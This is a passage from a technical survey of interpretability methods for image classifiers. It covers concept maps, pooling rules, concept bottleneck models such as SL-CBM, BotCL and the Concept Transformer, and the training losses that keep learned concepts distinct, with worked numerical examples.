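*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* directly compares rules for pooling the maps of local features, but it does so to recover which parts belong to which objects. Mean pooling had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.893, compared with 0.36 for maximum pooling. Most of the part-object links that maximum pooling found were correct, but it missed more than three quarters of the true ones. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, so it is weak evidence about classifiers built on concept heads.

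### When the map adds up to the score

Mean pooling has a property that the other rules lack. Write $m_k(u)$ for the value of concept map $k$ at location $u$, $Z$ for the number of locations, $v^c_k$ for the weight of concept $k$ in class $c$, and $b^c$ for the bias, a constant that the classifier adds. The class score is

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k v^c_k\,\frac1Z\sum_u m_k(u)=b^c+\frac1Z\sum_u\Big(\sum_k v^c_k\,m_k(u)\Big).$$

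The bracketed term on the right is the combined map. Its mean plus the bias is the class score. This follows from swapping the order of two sums, as for the class activation map, but with concept maps in place of channels.

In the example, the combined map is

$$2\times[3,1,0,0]-[0,1,2,1]=[6,1,-2,-1].$$

Its mean is 1, the same as the score in the table. Each location contributes a quarter of its value, so the first location adds 1.5 to the score and the third subtracts 0.5. Setting the first feature vector to zero would lower the score by 1.5. Draelos and Carin compare a final layer of this kind to an ordinary regression, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ add up to the whole prediction.

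The map therefore shows exactly how much each location in the feature map contributes to the score, apart from the bias, which has no location. It does not necessarily show how much each pixel contributes.

Benou and Riklin Raviv corrected the misclassified traffic light by adding a constant $\beta$ to part of a concept map. If the pooling is a mean, the equality implies that adding $\beta$ at any $n$ locations changes the class score by $v^c_k\,\beta n/Z$. Raising the values for "a flashing light" at the same number of locations in the sky would then have worked just as well, so the correction does not show that the classifier uses the concept's position.

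An exact map also doesn't guarantee that the concepts are the right ones. When the concept heads are linear, their filters and the class weights merge into a single filter, here $2\times(1,0)-(0,1)=(2,-1)$, which produces the combined map directly from the feature vectors. Other concepts can lead to the same filter. For example, the model could use a broader concept, "any plumage marking", in place of stripes, with the filter $(1,1)$ and the map $[3,2,2,1]$. With a weight of 3 for yellow and −1 for the new concept, the combined map is again $[6,1,-2,-1]$. The class score is also the same, but the user reads a different explanation.

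Post-hoc concept bottlenecks take a trained network, measure its features along a set of concept directions, and train a new classifier on the results. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. Accuracy was similar to that of standard post-hoc bottlenecks of the same size, and it approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of random directions grew. With mean pooling, maps of random directions would add up to the class score as exactly as maps of concepts such as beaks and wings.

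### What breaks the equality

With maximum pooling, the example's class score is 4, while the mean of the combined map is still 1. The map's values add up to 4 only by coincidence. If the fourth feature vector were $(0,2)$ instead of $(0,1)$, the score would stay at 4 and the sum would fall to 3. The yellow score comes entirely from the first location and the stripes score entirely from the third, so a correct map would be $[6,0,-2,0]$. The combined map has nonzero values at the second and fourth locations, which contributed nothing to the score. ProtoPNet shows the best-matching patch for each prototype, which fits its pooling rule better than a weighted sum of whole maps would.

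Even when a map fully accounts for the class score, the way it is displayed can mislead. It is common to keep only the positive values and rescale them to a range from 0 to 1. In the example, this leaves $[6,1,0,0]$ before rescaling, with a mean of 1.75 instead of 1. The user sees the yellow patch but not the stripes that lowered the score by 0.75. Rescaling also hides how large the values were, so the map would look identical if every value were a hundred times smaller.

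Evidence against a class matters even more when two classes compete. Suppose both concepts have a weight of 1 for a rival class. The rival's map is $[3,2,2,1]$ and its score is 2, so it beats the first class, which scored 1. The rival's map is brightest at the first location. But subtracting the first class's map from it gives $[-3,1,4,2]$, which shows that the first location favoured the first class and that the third contributed most to the rival's lead. A heatmap of the winning class would therefore be brightest where the evidence for the other class was strongest.

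*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) makes this comparison the main explanation. Its classifier processes medical images with a frozen DINOv3 vision transformer and sorts its 144 learned concepts into a few axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. Every concept adds a non-negative amount to each class score. The contributions of the axes, plus any difference in the constant terms, add up to the difference in score between the predicted diagnosis and its rival. The researchers can therefore remove one axis and classify again. When they planted a shortcut in the training images, it appeared on a single axis, and removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where a strong shortcut was misleading.

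Tanh also breaks the equality, because it flattens out as its input grows. Its value is 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. In BotCL, a concept that gets full attention at three locations therefore has almost the same score as one that fills the image. In the example, deleting the brightest location in the stripes map removes 31% of that concept's attention but lowers its score only from 0.993 to 0.961.

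The combined map can even have the wrong sign. Suppose one concept has a weight of 1 and full attention at five locations, and another has a weight of −1.4 and full attention at one. The combined map is positive at five locations and negative at one, and its values add up to 3.6. But the score is

$$\tanh(5)-1.4\tanh(1)\approx1.00-1.07=-0.07.$$

A designer could correct the total by rescaling each concept's map to sum to the concept's actual contribution. The maps of Huang and colleagues do this by spreading each concept's evidence over that concept's attention, which adds up to 1 across the image. The total would be correct even if the attention were on the wrong patches. The network calculates how strongly a concept is present from the whole region at once, through a nonlinear function, so a patch's value in the map is a share of the evidence assigned in proportion to attention, not a separate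 term in the network's sum as it is with mean pooling and linear heads.

### SL-CBM and the step after the maps

Even when the concept maps and the classifier are both linear, a step between them can break the equality. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed *SL-CBM* to make concept bottlenecks highlight the right regions. The main version uses a frozen CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and processes each image in two branches.

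One branch applies a 1×1 convolution to the image patch vectors, producing one map per concept that keeps the locations. The other branch compares CLIP's summary vector for the whole image with the vector for each concept's name, producing one similarity per concept without locations. A cross-attention module uses learned weights to combine the maps and similarities into the final concept scores, which a linear classifier turns into class scores. Training uses class and concept labels and a penalty meant to keep the maps concise.

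For the class map, SL-CBM takes the classifier's weights and applies them to the concept maps:

$$S_c=\sum_k v^c_k\,S_k.$$

The classifier multiplies those weights by the scores that come out of the cross-attention, not by the maps, so this only resembles the favourable case. The summary vector also affects those scores but isn't shown on the map. Suppose the two concept maps from the example went through such a step, and the whole-image summary reduced the yellow score from 1 to 0.5. The class score would fall from 1 to 0, while the displayed map would still be $[6,1,-2,-1]$. Unlike a heatmap drawn afterwards, the map is part of the computation, but it leaves out some of what determines the score.

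Zhang and colleagues tested the network on RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes, with outlines for 18 visual attributes. They compared it with PCBM, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, and CSS, another bottleneck based on CLIP. Neither produces its own maps, so the researchers used Grad-CAM for both. SL-CBM had the highest class accuracy, 99.1%, with CSS at 98.7%. The results for the concept maps, in per cent, are more mixed:

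| Network and backbone | IoU (higher is better) | Compact IoU (higher) | Average drop (lower) | Average increase (higher) | Average gain (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet-50 | 6.16 | 21.61 | 0.62 | 46.73 | 0.67 |
| PCBM, ViT-B/16 | 4.65 | 13.87 | **0.55** | **65.38** | 9.69 |
| CSS, CLIP ViT-B/16 | **17.13** | 39.32 | 7.30 | 34.28 | 10.53 |
| SL-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16.21 | **44.57** | 3.65 | 47.87 | **13.36** |

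IoU, or intersection over union, is the overlap between the highlighted region and the annotated one, divided by the area the two cover together. Compact IoU divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone. The other three measures use the map as a mask that hides the less highlighted parts of the image. Average drop is how much the class probability falls as a result, average increase is how often it rises, and average gain is how much it rises.

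SL-CBM leads on compact IoU and average gain, but CSS has the better ordinary IoU and PCBM has the better average drop and average increase. These differences make sense given how the measures work. Compact IoU, which the paper introduces, does not penalise a map for missing most of the concept, so a small patch in the right place scores well. Average drop favours large maps, because a mask that hides nothing causes no drop. Zhang and colleagues observe that the competing transformer-based methods often highlight the entire image, which may explain some of PCBM's advantage. They consider average gain, on which SL-CBM leads, the most reliable of the three masking measures because it is harder to game.

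For maps of whole classes, SL-CBM also has the highest ordinary IoU, at 0.14 against 0.09 for the next-best method. These values may be fractions, although the table labels them as percentages, because an overlap of 0.14% would be almost none. On the CUB birds with a ResNet-18, a convolutional backbone, SL-CBM had the best average drop (4.2%, against 6.8% for CSS) and average gain (10.6%, against 9.0% for CSS), and CSS had the best average increase.

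Draelos and Carin point out that when a class map is known to be exact, its IoU measures how much the network relies on the object. SL-CBM's class map isn't exact, so a low IoU could be due to the network or to the missing step.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with their true values on CUB, which made SL-CBM more accurate and the two rival models less accurate. This is encouraging for SL-CBM's concept scores, but it doesn't test the maps, because the replacement happens after they have been used.

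### Faithful by construction

Supporters of built-in explanations argue that if the displayed quantities are the terms the network adds up to get its answer, the explanation cannot differ from the computation. *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Concept Transformer as a replacement for a network's final classifier and states this argument as a theorem.

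Each image patch in a Concept Transformer distributes one unit of attention among the concepts. Averaging over the patches gives each concept $k$ a relevance score $\gamma_k$. Each concept also has a fixed effect $v^c_k$ on each class, and the class score is

$$y^c=\sum_k v^c_k\,\gamma_k.$$

The model mean-pools its concept maps, which consist of attention values, and passes the results to a linear classifier to get the class score. Weighting the maps by the effects would give a combined map whose mean equals the class score.

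The theorem states that setting a concept's relevance to zero, with everything else unchanged, must lower the probability of the class whose score the concept raises most. This is because removing the concept divides the exponential of each class score by a factor that is largest for that class, so its share of the total falls. For instance, if a concept with a relevance of 0.5 has an effect of 2 on one class and 0 on its only rival, and the scores are otherwise equal, removing the concept lowers the first class's probability from 73% to 50%.

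The guarantee holds, but it is narrow, because the network could not produce the edited state itself. Attention taken from one concept has to go to others, so even when a picture shows none of the listed concepts, the network still distributes all its attention among them.

Rigotti and colleagues also tested a model with a vision transformer backbone on CUB. They revealed each picture patch by patch, starting with the patches that had the highest attention to some concept. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. The attention values therefore give some indication of which patches matter, although random order is a weak baseline.

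FA-CNN, the convolutional network in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026), simplifies the final step further by removing the learned classifier weights. Each class has its own group of final channels, about six per class in the larger networks, and the class score is the average of all values in the group. The gradient of that score is the same positive constant at every location in the group and zero in all other channels, and the ReLU has already removed negative values. Farvardin and Chapman prove that the Grad-CAM map for a class is therefore the plain average of its channels.

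This looks like a special case of the identity that Zhou and colleagues found, with the weights fixed in advance. FA-CNN's map is exact because the network averages over locations, not because the map matches Grad-CAM. It is exact only for the score before the final step, which divides each class score by the sum of all class scores.

The design loses little accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FA-CNN reached 81.8%, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 trained in the same minimal way and 83.4% for one trained with a standard recipe.

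A network with no negative values or weights cannot show evidence against a class, which limits its explanations. Farvardin and Chapman deleted pixels in an order set by each kind of map and measured how well accuracy held up. When they deleted up to 20% of the pixels, their maps did worse than RISE and K-Occlusion, two slow methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Those methods also mark negative evidence, and deleting it can raise accuracy. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that this explains the gap. One remedy they propose is to treat evidence for other classes as evidence against the class being explained, much as a map of the difference between two classes does.

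### Does attention explain anything?

Before the Concept Transformer appeared, researchers had disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied language models and found that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. If so, it is hard to see why the learned weights should count as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternatives do not discredit the weights a model learned, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Rigotti and colleagues describe the debate as unsettled and consider attention least reliable in deep networks, where decisions depend on several interacting inputs.

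Much of the difficulty arises because attention weights set how much of each vector passes to the next step, so their effect depends on the vectors and on all later steps. If two words have identical vectors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. A word with a large weight may also have no influence on the result if later layers discard its contribution.

The additive design removes the later layers. A Concept Transformer only adds the concepts' contributions and converts the totals to probabilities, and each concept's effect on each class is a fixed number that anyone can look up. A concept with a large relevance score therefore contributes little only if its effect is small. BotCL gets part of the same benefit by giving its linear classifier only the attention totals, although tanh distorts them. In both designs, the benefit depends on the classifier receiving nothing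 else, so networks that pass on a whole vector for each concept lose it.

But interchangeable weights are still a problem. If "black crown" and "black nape" have the same effect on every class, the network can move attention from one to the other without changing any score, which would give the user two different explanations of the same prediction.

The theorem also assumes a single attention head (one set of attention weights), but the experiments use several. Each head can give a concept a different effect, and the published code returns the attention averaged over the heads. Suppose a concept has an effect of 1 in one head and −1 in another. Relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in those heads contribute 0.6 to the class score, while scores of 0.2 and 0.8 contribute −0.6. The code returns an average of 0.5 in both cases. The class score is still a sum, but the displayed averages are not the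 terms being added.

The theorem takes the attention values as given, so it does not establish that they measure the named concepts. For that, the Concept Transformer needs an extra loss that compares the attention values with human labels during training. Rigotti and colleagues varied the strength of this loss on aPY, a dataset of everyday objects with labelled attributes, using a transformer with a ResNet-50 at its input. The mean squared error between attention and labels was 0.246 without the loss and 0.060 at its strongest setting. Accuracy was 61.2% in both cases, and the proof of faithfulness applies to both networks.

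## Training losses that keep concepts apart

Networks usually learn to classify by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the correct class gets a high probability. It depends only on the class scores, so two sets of concepts with the same class scores have the same loss. Suppose a class has a weight of 2 for yellow feathers. If a second concept head learns the same filter and each of the two gets a weight of 1, the class scores stay the same, but the user now sees the same concept twice.

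Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, can even favour duplicate concepts. A single classifier weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two weights of 1 add only 2.

Heads tend to duplicate one another because they all learn from the same classification error. If a throat patch is the easiest way to recognise a species, each head can reduce the error by detecting that patch. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes this tendency in prototype networks, where unconstrained prototypes drift towards the most discriminative region. Random starting values make the heads differ at first, but if two heads and their class weights become identical, they get the same updates and stay identical. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about prototypes in networks that learn without labels.

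Classification alone keeps concepts apart when the task requires every distinction. In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on pictures of two coloured shapes. There were 15 concepts, counting each shape, each colour and each coloured shape. When the network had to identify the exact combination from 45 labels, its filters recovered the concepts very well with or without extra losses. When it only had to detect a square, the filters in its second layer matched 10 of the 15 concepts without the extra losses and 14 with them. Bird classification is often closer to the square-detection task, because a few features may be enough to separate the species.

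### Losses that compare features

BotCL has two losses that act on the concept features $v_\kappa$, the sums of feature vectors weighted by each concept's attention. The first rewards consistency:

$$l_{\text{con}}=-\frac1k\sum_\kappa\ \sum_{v_\kappa,\,v'_\kappa\in H_\kappa}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(v_\kappa,v'_\kappa)}{|H_\kappa|(|H_\kappa|-1)}.$$

Here sim is cosine similarity and $k$ is the number of concepts. The set $H_\kappa$ holds the concept's features from images in the current training batch where the concept's score is above the batch average. The loss is low when the concept's features are similar across all these images.

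The second loss rewards distinctiveness. It takes the mean feature $\bar v_\kappa$ of each concept over the same images and compares it with the mean features of the other concepts:

$$l_{\text{dis}}=\sum_{\kappa\neq\kappa'}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(\bar v_\kappa,\bar v_{\kappa'})}{k(k-1)}.$$

If two concepts have mean features $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, their cosine similarity is $1\times0.6+0\times0.8=0.6$, since both vectors have length 1. The loss counts the pair once in each order and divides the sum by $k(k-1)=2$, which gives $(0.6+0.6)/2=0.6$. It would be 1 for identical features and 0 for orthogonal ones. BotCL multiplies this loss by 0.05, so the pair adds 0.03 to the total loss.

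The loss is an average over pairs of concepts, so one duplicate barely affects it. BotCL uses 50 concepts for photographs, which makes 2,450 ordered pairs. If two concepts were identical and all other pairs were orthogonal, the loss would be $2/2450\approx0.0008$, or 0.00004 after weighting. The gradient also vanishes when two features point in exactly the same direction, because cosine similarity is at its maximum there. The loss can therefore discourage concepts from converging but can't separate two that already coincide.

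The loss can also penalise pairs of concepts that people would want to keep. For example, a wing's colour and pattern occupy the same locations, so the heads for these two concepts would attend to the same feature vectors and produce nearly the same concept feature.

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, compare when concepts respond instead. They attach an explanation network to a finished classifier. For each class, it compresses one fully connected layer into five numbers, the concepts, and a weighted sum of these numbers has to reproduce the class score. A network could do this by making one of the concepts equal to the class score, which would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing. To avoid this, the concepts must also rebuild part of the original layer. If $Q_k$ is the average squared error in rebuilding entry $k$ of the layer's $S_z$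 entries, the reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{SR}}=\frac1{S_z}\sum_k\log(1+q\,Q_k),$$

where $q$ is a constant. The logarithm grows slowly when errors are large, so the concepts can rebuild some entries well and ignore the others, including those that have nothing to do with the class.

The separation loss is the pull-away term. For $n$ concepts, it is

$$L_{\text{PT}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l}\sum_{l'\neq l}\left(\frac{E_l^\top E_{l'}}{\|E_l\|\,\|E_{l'}\|}\right)^2,$$

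where $E_l$ lists the values of concept $l$ on all the training images. The loss is low when the concepts respond to different images. If two images gave the lists $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, it would be $0.6^2=0.36$. Squaring makes orthogonality the best outcome, whereas BotCL's distinctiveness loss keeps falling if features can point in opposite directions.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with a plain network trained only to reproduce the class score, using the CUB birds and a VGG-19 classifier. They drew a heatmap for each concept with a separate post-hoc method and measured how strongly the maps overlapped, with 0 meaning no correlation. The overlap was 0.66 with their method and 0.98 with the plain network. Each map from their method also covered fewer parts of the bird, roughly 7 of 16 regions compared with 11 for the plain network, if their entropy measure uses natural logarithms.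 Replacing the class score with its reconstruction left 99.99% of test predictions unchanged. The plain network also lacked the reconstruction loss, so the comparison does not show how much the pull-away term contributed.

Another of their comparisons shows that concepts can be better separated but less faithful to the network's predictions. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild the layer, not to reproduce the class score, had slightly less overlap, 0.63. However, using its approximation of the class score left only 69% of predictions unchanged.

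ProtoPNet has a "separation cost", but it separates the prototypes of one class from images of other classes. Write $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes that belong to the class of image $i$, and let $z$ range over that image's feature vectors. The two costs, averaged over $n$ training images, are

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_z\|z-p_j\|^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_z\|z-p_j\|^2.$$

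The cluster cost is low when every image has some location close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low when every location is far from the prototypes of all other classes. Suppose an image's closest matches to two prototypes of its own class have squared distances of 0.1 and 3, and its closest match to any other class's prototype has a squared distance of 0.5. The image contributes 0.1 to the average for the cluster cost and −0.5 to the average for the separation cost. Both contributions would stay the same if the second prototype became a copy of the first.

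Neither cost therefore prevents duplicates within a class. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that the ten prototypes ProtoPNet learns for each class were often redundant. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), a successor, adds a loss that makes the prototypes within a class more orthogonal, because its method of separating classes does not encourage diversity within them.

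MACE separates concepts within a class using a triplet loss on its embeddings, the lists of 32 numbers it computes from each concept map:

$$\big[\|e^a-e^p\|^2-\|e^a-e^n\|^2+\alpha\big]_+.$$

The embeddings $e^a$ and $e^p$ come from the same concept in two images, and $e^n$ comes from a different concept. The brackets set negative values to zero, so the loss is zero once $e^n$ is farther from $e^a$ than $e^p$ is by a margin $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues normalise the embeddings and set $\alpha=1$, which they say makes different concepts orthogonal. But if the vectors have length 1 and the matching ones coincide, the loss is already zero at an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonality would need a margin of 2.

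The weight on such penalties is difficult to choose. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* argues that cross-entropy systematically overpowers soft penalties, so prototypes still end up on the same region. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) penalises similarity between the directions that represent concepts in a trained network, but warns that too much weight on the penalty will probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts. In its face data, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together and have very similar directions. A penalty strong enough to make these directions orthogonal may also remove some of what identifies a smile.

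### Losses that act on location

Varshneya and colleagues divide the filters of each convolutional layer into groups before training, with the aim that each group learns one concept. They convert each filter's activation map into values $\psi_j$ between 0 and 1, one for each location $j$. Their spatial loss measures how far these values spread from their centre $c$:

$$L_s=\frac{\sum_j\psi_j\,\|j-c\|}{\sum_j\psi_j},\qquad c=\frac{\sum_j j\,\psi_j}{\sum_j\psi_j}.$$

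On a row of four locations, the map $[0,1,0,0]$ has a loss of 0. The map $[1,0,0,1]$ is centred midway between the second and third locations, so both active locations are 1.5 steps away and the loss is 1.5. The loss therefore favours filters that respond in one compact area. It penalises a correct map of two outstretched wings, and it does not stop two filters from responding in the same area.

Two other terms organise the groups. One rewards filters in the same group for overlapping, using a soft version of one minus IoU:

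$$D=\frac{2d}{s_1+s_2+d}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the totals of the two filters' values, and $d$ is the total absolute difference between them, location by location. For the maps $[1,1,0,0]$ and $[0,1,1,0]$, which share one of three active locations, all three totals are 2, so the result is $4/6$, or $1-1/3$. The other term replaces weight decay with a block norm, the sum of the sizes of the groups' weight matrices:

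$$R_{\text{bn}}=\sum_{l,g}\|w_{gl}\|_F,$$

where $w_{gl}$ contains the weights of group $g$ in layer $l$. Since these sizes aren't squared, splitting one concept between two groups no longer reduces the penalty. The aim is for a few groups to do most of the work and for the rest to shrink.

Varshneya and colleagues tested the result by counting how many annotated categories, such as objects and colours, the filters in each layer matched, then adding the counts across layers. For AlexNet trained on Places365, the total rose from 130 with weight decay to 173 with the block norm alone and 185 with all three terms. Most of the gain came from the block norm rather than the losses on location. The total rose much less on ImageNet, from 136 to 141 for AlexNet and from 259 to 266 for VGG-16. Varshneya and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in each case, but their ImageNet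 results show a drop of about 1.2 percentage points for both networks. The counts measure localization, so they do not show whether the class scores depend on the matched regions.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also regularises groups of convolutional filters, in a concept bottleneck with labelled concepts. It argues that this regularisation can improve accuracy by making the network rely less on background cues and mixed evidence.

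SL-CBM uses an entropy loss, which its designers describe as encouraging concise maps:

$$L_e=\sum_{i,j}H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(S^{(i,j)})\big).$$

$S^{(i,j)}$ contains the values of the concept maps at row $i$ and column $j$. The softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy $H$ is low when one share dominates. As written, the loss therefore pushes each location toward a single concept. With two concepts that both score 2 at a location, each has a share of one half and the entropy is 0.69. If they score 4 and 0 instead, the entropy is 0.09.

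Under this loss, one concept could win every location and fill the whole image without raising the loss. The loss also rewards assigning a patch of background to some concept even when all 18 RIVAL-10 concepts score equally low there, because equal scores give the highest possible entropy. BotCL avoids this second problem in its own competition between concepts for handwritten digits by multiplying the shares by a sigmoid, which can keep every concept's value low.

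Zhang and colleagues tried eight weights for the entropy loss and chose 5 as the best compromise between their measures. Much larger weights made the maps too sparse, and performance fell sharply. With a ResNet-18 on CUB, they used a weight of 1.

*OPAL* (2026), a prototype network, builds competition into the network itself by applying a softmax across prototypes. It measures collapse with a score that is 0 when all prototypes of a class peak at different locations and 1 when they all peak at the same one. With the softmax, the score was close to 0 on five datasets of similar-looking classes. However, a low score does not guarantee that the prototypes represent different concepts, since two of them could respond to neighbouring patches of one wing.

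### Losses that act on concept scores

BotCL's quantization loss pushes each concept score $t$ towards 0 or 1. It first rescales the scores to $\hat t=2t-1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and then computes

$$l_{\text{qua}}=\frac1{k|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\big\|\,|\hat t|-\mathbf 1\,\big\|^2,$$

where $B$ is the batch of images and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. A score of 0.5 adds 1 to the sum and a score of 0.9 adds 0.04, while 0 and 1 add nothing. This makes it easier to read a score as "present" or "absent", but it does not make different concepts respond to different things.

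The network also needs a reason to learn informative concepts without concept labels. Wang and colleagues tried two losses for this. The reconstruction loss sends the concept scores to a decoder $D$, which tries to redraw the image:

$$l_{\text{rec}}=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\|D(t)-x\|^2.$$

A reconstruction loss rewards scores that together contain enough information to recover the picture. Scores can plausibly do this for handwritten digits, where a stroke's identity largely determines its position, but a short list of scores cannot record where a bird is perching or what is behind it.

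The contrastive loss compares the concept scores of two images, $\hat t$ and $\hat t'$, using their class labels:

$$l_{\text{ret}}=-\frac1{|B|}\sum\alpha\log J,\qquad J=\begin{cases}\sigma(\hat t^\top\hat t') & \text{same class}\\ 1-\sigma(\hat t^\top\hat t') & \text{different classes.}\end{cases}$$

The sum runs over pairs of images, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\alpha$ gives more weight to same-class pairs because they are rarer. The loss is lower when images of the same class have similar scores and images of different classes have different scores. For example, if two images of one species both have concept scores of $(1,0)$, their rescaled scores are both $(1,-1)$ and their dot product is 2, so the unweighted loss is 0.13. If the second image scores $(1,1)$ instead, the dot product is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

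The contrastive version was more accurate on every dataset except MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The table shows classification accuracy, with an ordinary network for comparison (a LeNet for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets).

| Dataset | BotCL, contrastive | BotCL, reconstruction | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.795 | 0.720 | 0.786 |
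| Synthetic shapes | 0.998 | 0.785 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

These results fit the researchers' explanation that reconstruction works only when concepts are closely tied to positions. But the MNIST difference is small, and accuracy doesn't measure how understandable the concepts are under each loss. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the contrastive loss and found that the loss improved accuracy in almost every case, especially on CUB and the synthetic shapes. They call this interesting because the contrastive loss uses the same labels as the classification loss.

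SL-CBM has an optional contrastive loss of a more standard form, meant to make concept embeddings similar within a class and distinct between classes:

$$L_c=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_m)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is large when embedding $f_i$ is closer to its partner $f_j$ than to the others, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Zhang and colleagues call this loss essential in their conclusion, but its default weight is 0. Switching it on made class accuracy and localization less stable and left concept accuracy about the same. Without it, the maps highlighted larger regions and had a better average gain.

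Whereas these contrastive losses compare images, CoAt-CBM, which Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced, contrasts the concepts within one image. The network uses a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14. Each concept has a learned query that gathers information from the image patches and from CLIP's summary vector. The concept score $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the result and CLIP's vector for the concept's description. The loss is

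$$L_{\text{CCO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{i\in N}e^{s_i/\tau}}.$$

$P$ contains the concepts listed for the image's class, and $N$ contains all the others. The loss is low when the concepts in $P$ account for most of the total score. Because the loss adds their scores together, one very high score can make up for several low ones.

Zhong and colleagues compared this loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, and with no concept loss at all. They took each image's highest-scoring concepts and asked GPT-4o, a multimodal AI model, whether each was relevant to the picture. The results, in per cent, were:

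| Loss on concept scores | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 relevant concepts | CUB accuracy | CUB relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 9.9 | 88.5 | 37.6 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 98.2 | 82.2 | 86.8 | 65.3 |
| Contrastive | 98.5 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 72.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network trained without a concept loss was almost as accurate as the best one, even though about nine in ten of its top concepts were irrelevant. This is strong evidence that classification accuracy is a poor measure of whether concept names are right. Most of the improvement in concept relevance came from using any loss on the concept scores. Making that loss contrastive added about seven points on both datasets.

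### Do BotCL's losses make its concepts distinct?

Wang and colleagues also varied the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses. Accuracy on CUB and ImageNet hardly changed, apart from a slight drop on CUB when the weights were zero. Training failed when the weights were large. The researchers suggest that different sets of concepts may classify images about equally well. Since they measured only accuracy on these datasets, the experiment does not show whether the losses made the concepts in photographs more distinct.

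The researchers could measure the concepts directly on artificial images, because they knew which shapes mattered. Each image contained several of 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. The 15 classes were logical combinations of those five, so one class might apply whenever either of two shapes appeared. After training the network on 18,000 images, the researchers matched each of the five shapes with the concept that covered it best.

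With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.925 for completeness, which measures how reliably a concept covers its shape, and 0.744 for purity, which measures how well it avoids the other important shapes. A map that covered the whole image would score 1 for completeness but only 0.2 for purity. Clustering the features of a ResNet-18 with k-means, a standard method that uses none of BotCL's losses, produced concepts that were purer (0.978) but less complete (0.816). A classifier that used these clusters was 74.7% accurate, compared with 99.8% for BotCL.

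The k-means result suggests that the features already separated the shapes and that training BotCL mixed some of them together. The classification task may explain this, because if a class applies whenever the second or fifth shape is present, a concept that responds to both is more useful to a linear classifier than a concept that responds to only one. BotCL still scored higher than k-means (0.452 compared with 0.272) on the researchers' separate measure of distinctiveness, which compares how much each concept covers each shape. Two concepts can differ on this measure by covering different mixtures of shapes, even if neither matches a single shape.

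The user study gives a weaker result for distinctiveness than for recognisability. Wang and colleagues measured how similar participants' descriptions of different concepts were (lower is better). For digits, BotCL scored 0.199, between 0.071 for hand-marked concepts and 0.438 for random scribbles. For CUB, BotCL scored 0.549, closer to the scribbles (0.574) than to the hand-marked concepts (0.512). According to the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, people mostly chose the words "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching". This limited vocabulary may have hidden differences, since even the hand-marked concepts were hard to tell apart by this measure, but the study is still poor evidence that people saw BotCL's bird concepts as distinct.

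A concept can also stay distinct from the others by never responding. BotCL leaves a concept out of the distinctiveness loss if no image in the batch contains it, and only 8 of the 20 concepts it learned for digits ever became active. Similarly, when Varshneya and colleagues tried a loss term to make corresponding groups in successive layers overlap, the filters went to zero, so they left the term out of their experiments.

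### Separate concepts can still detect the same species

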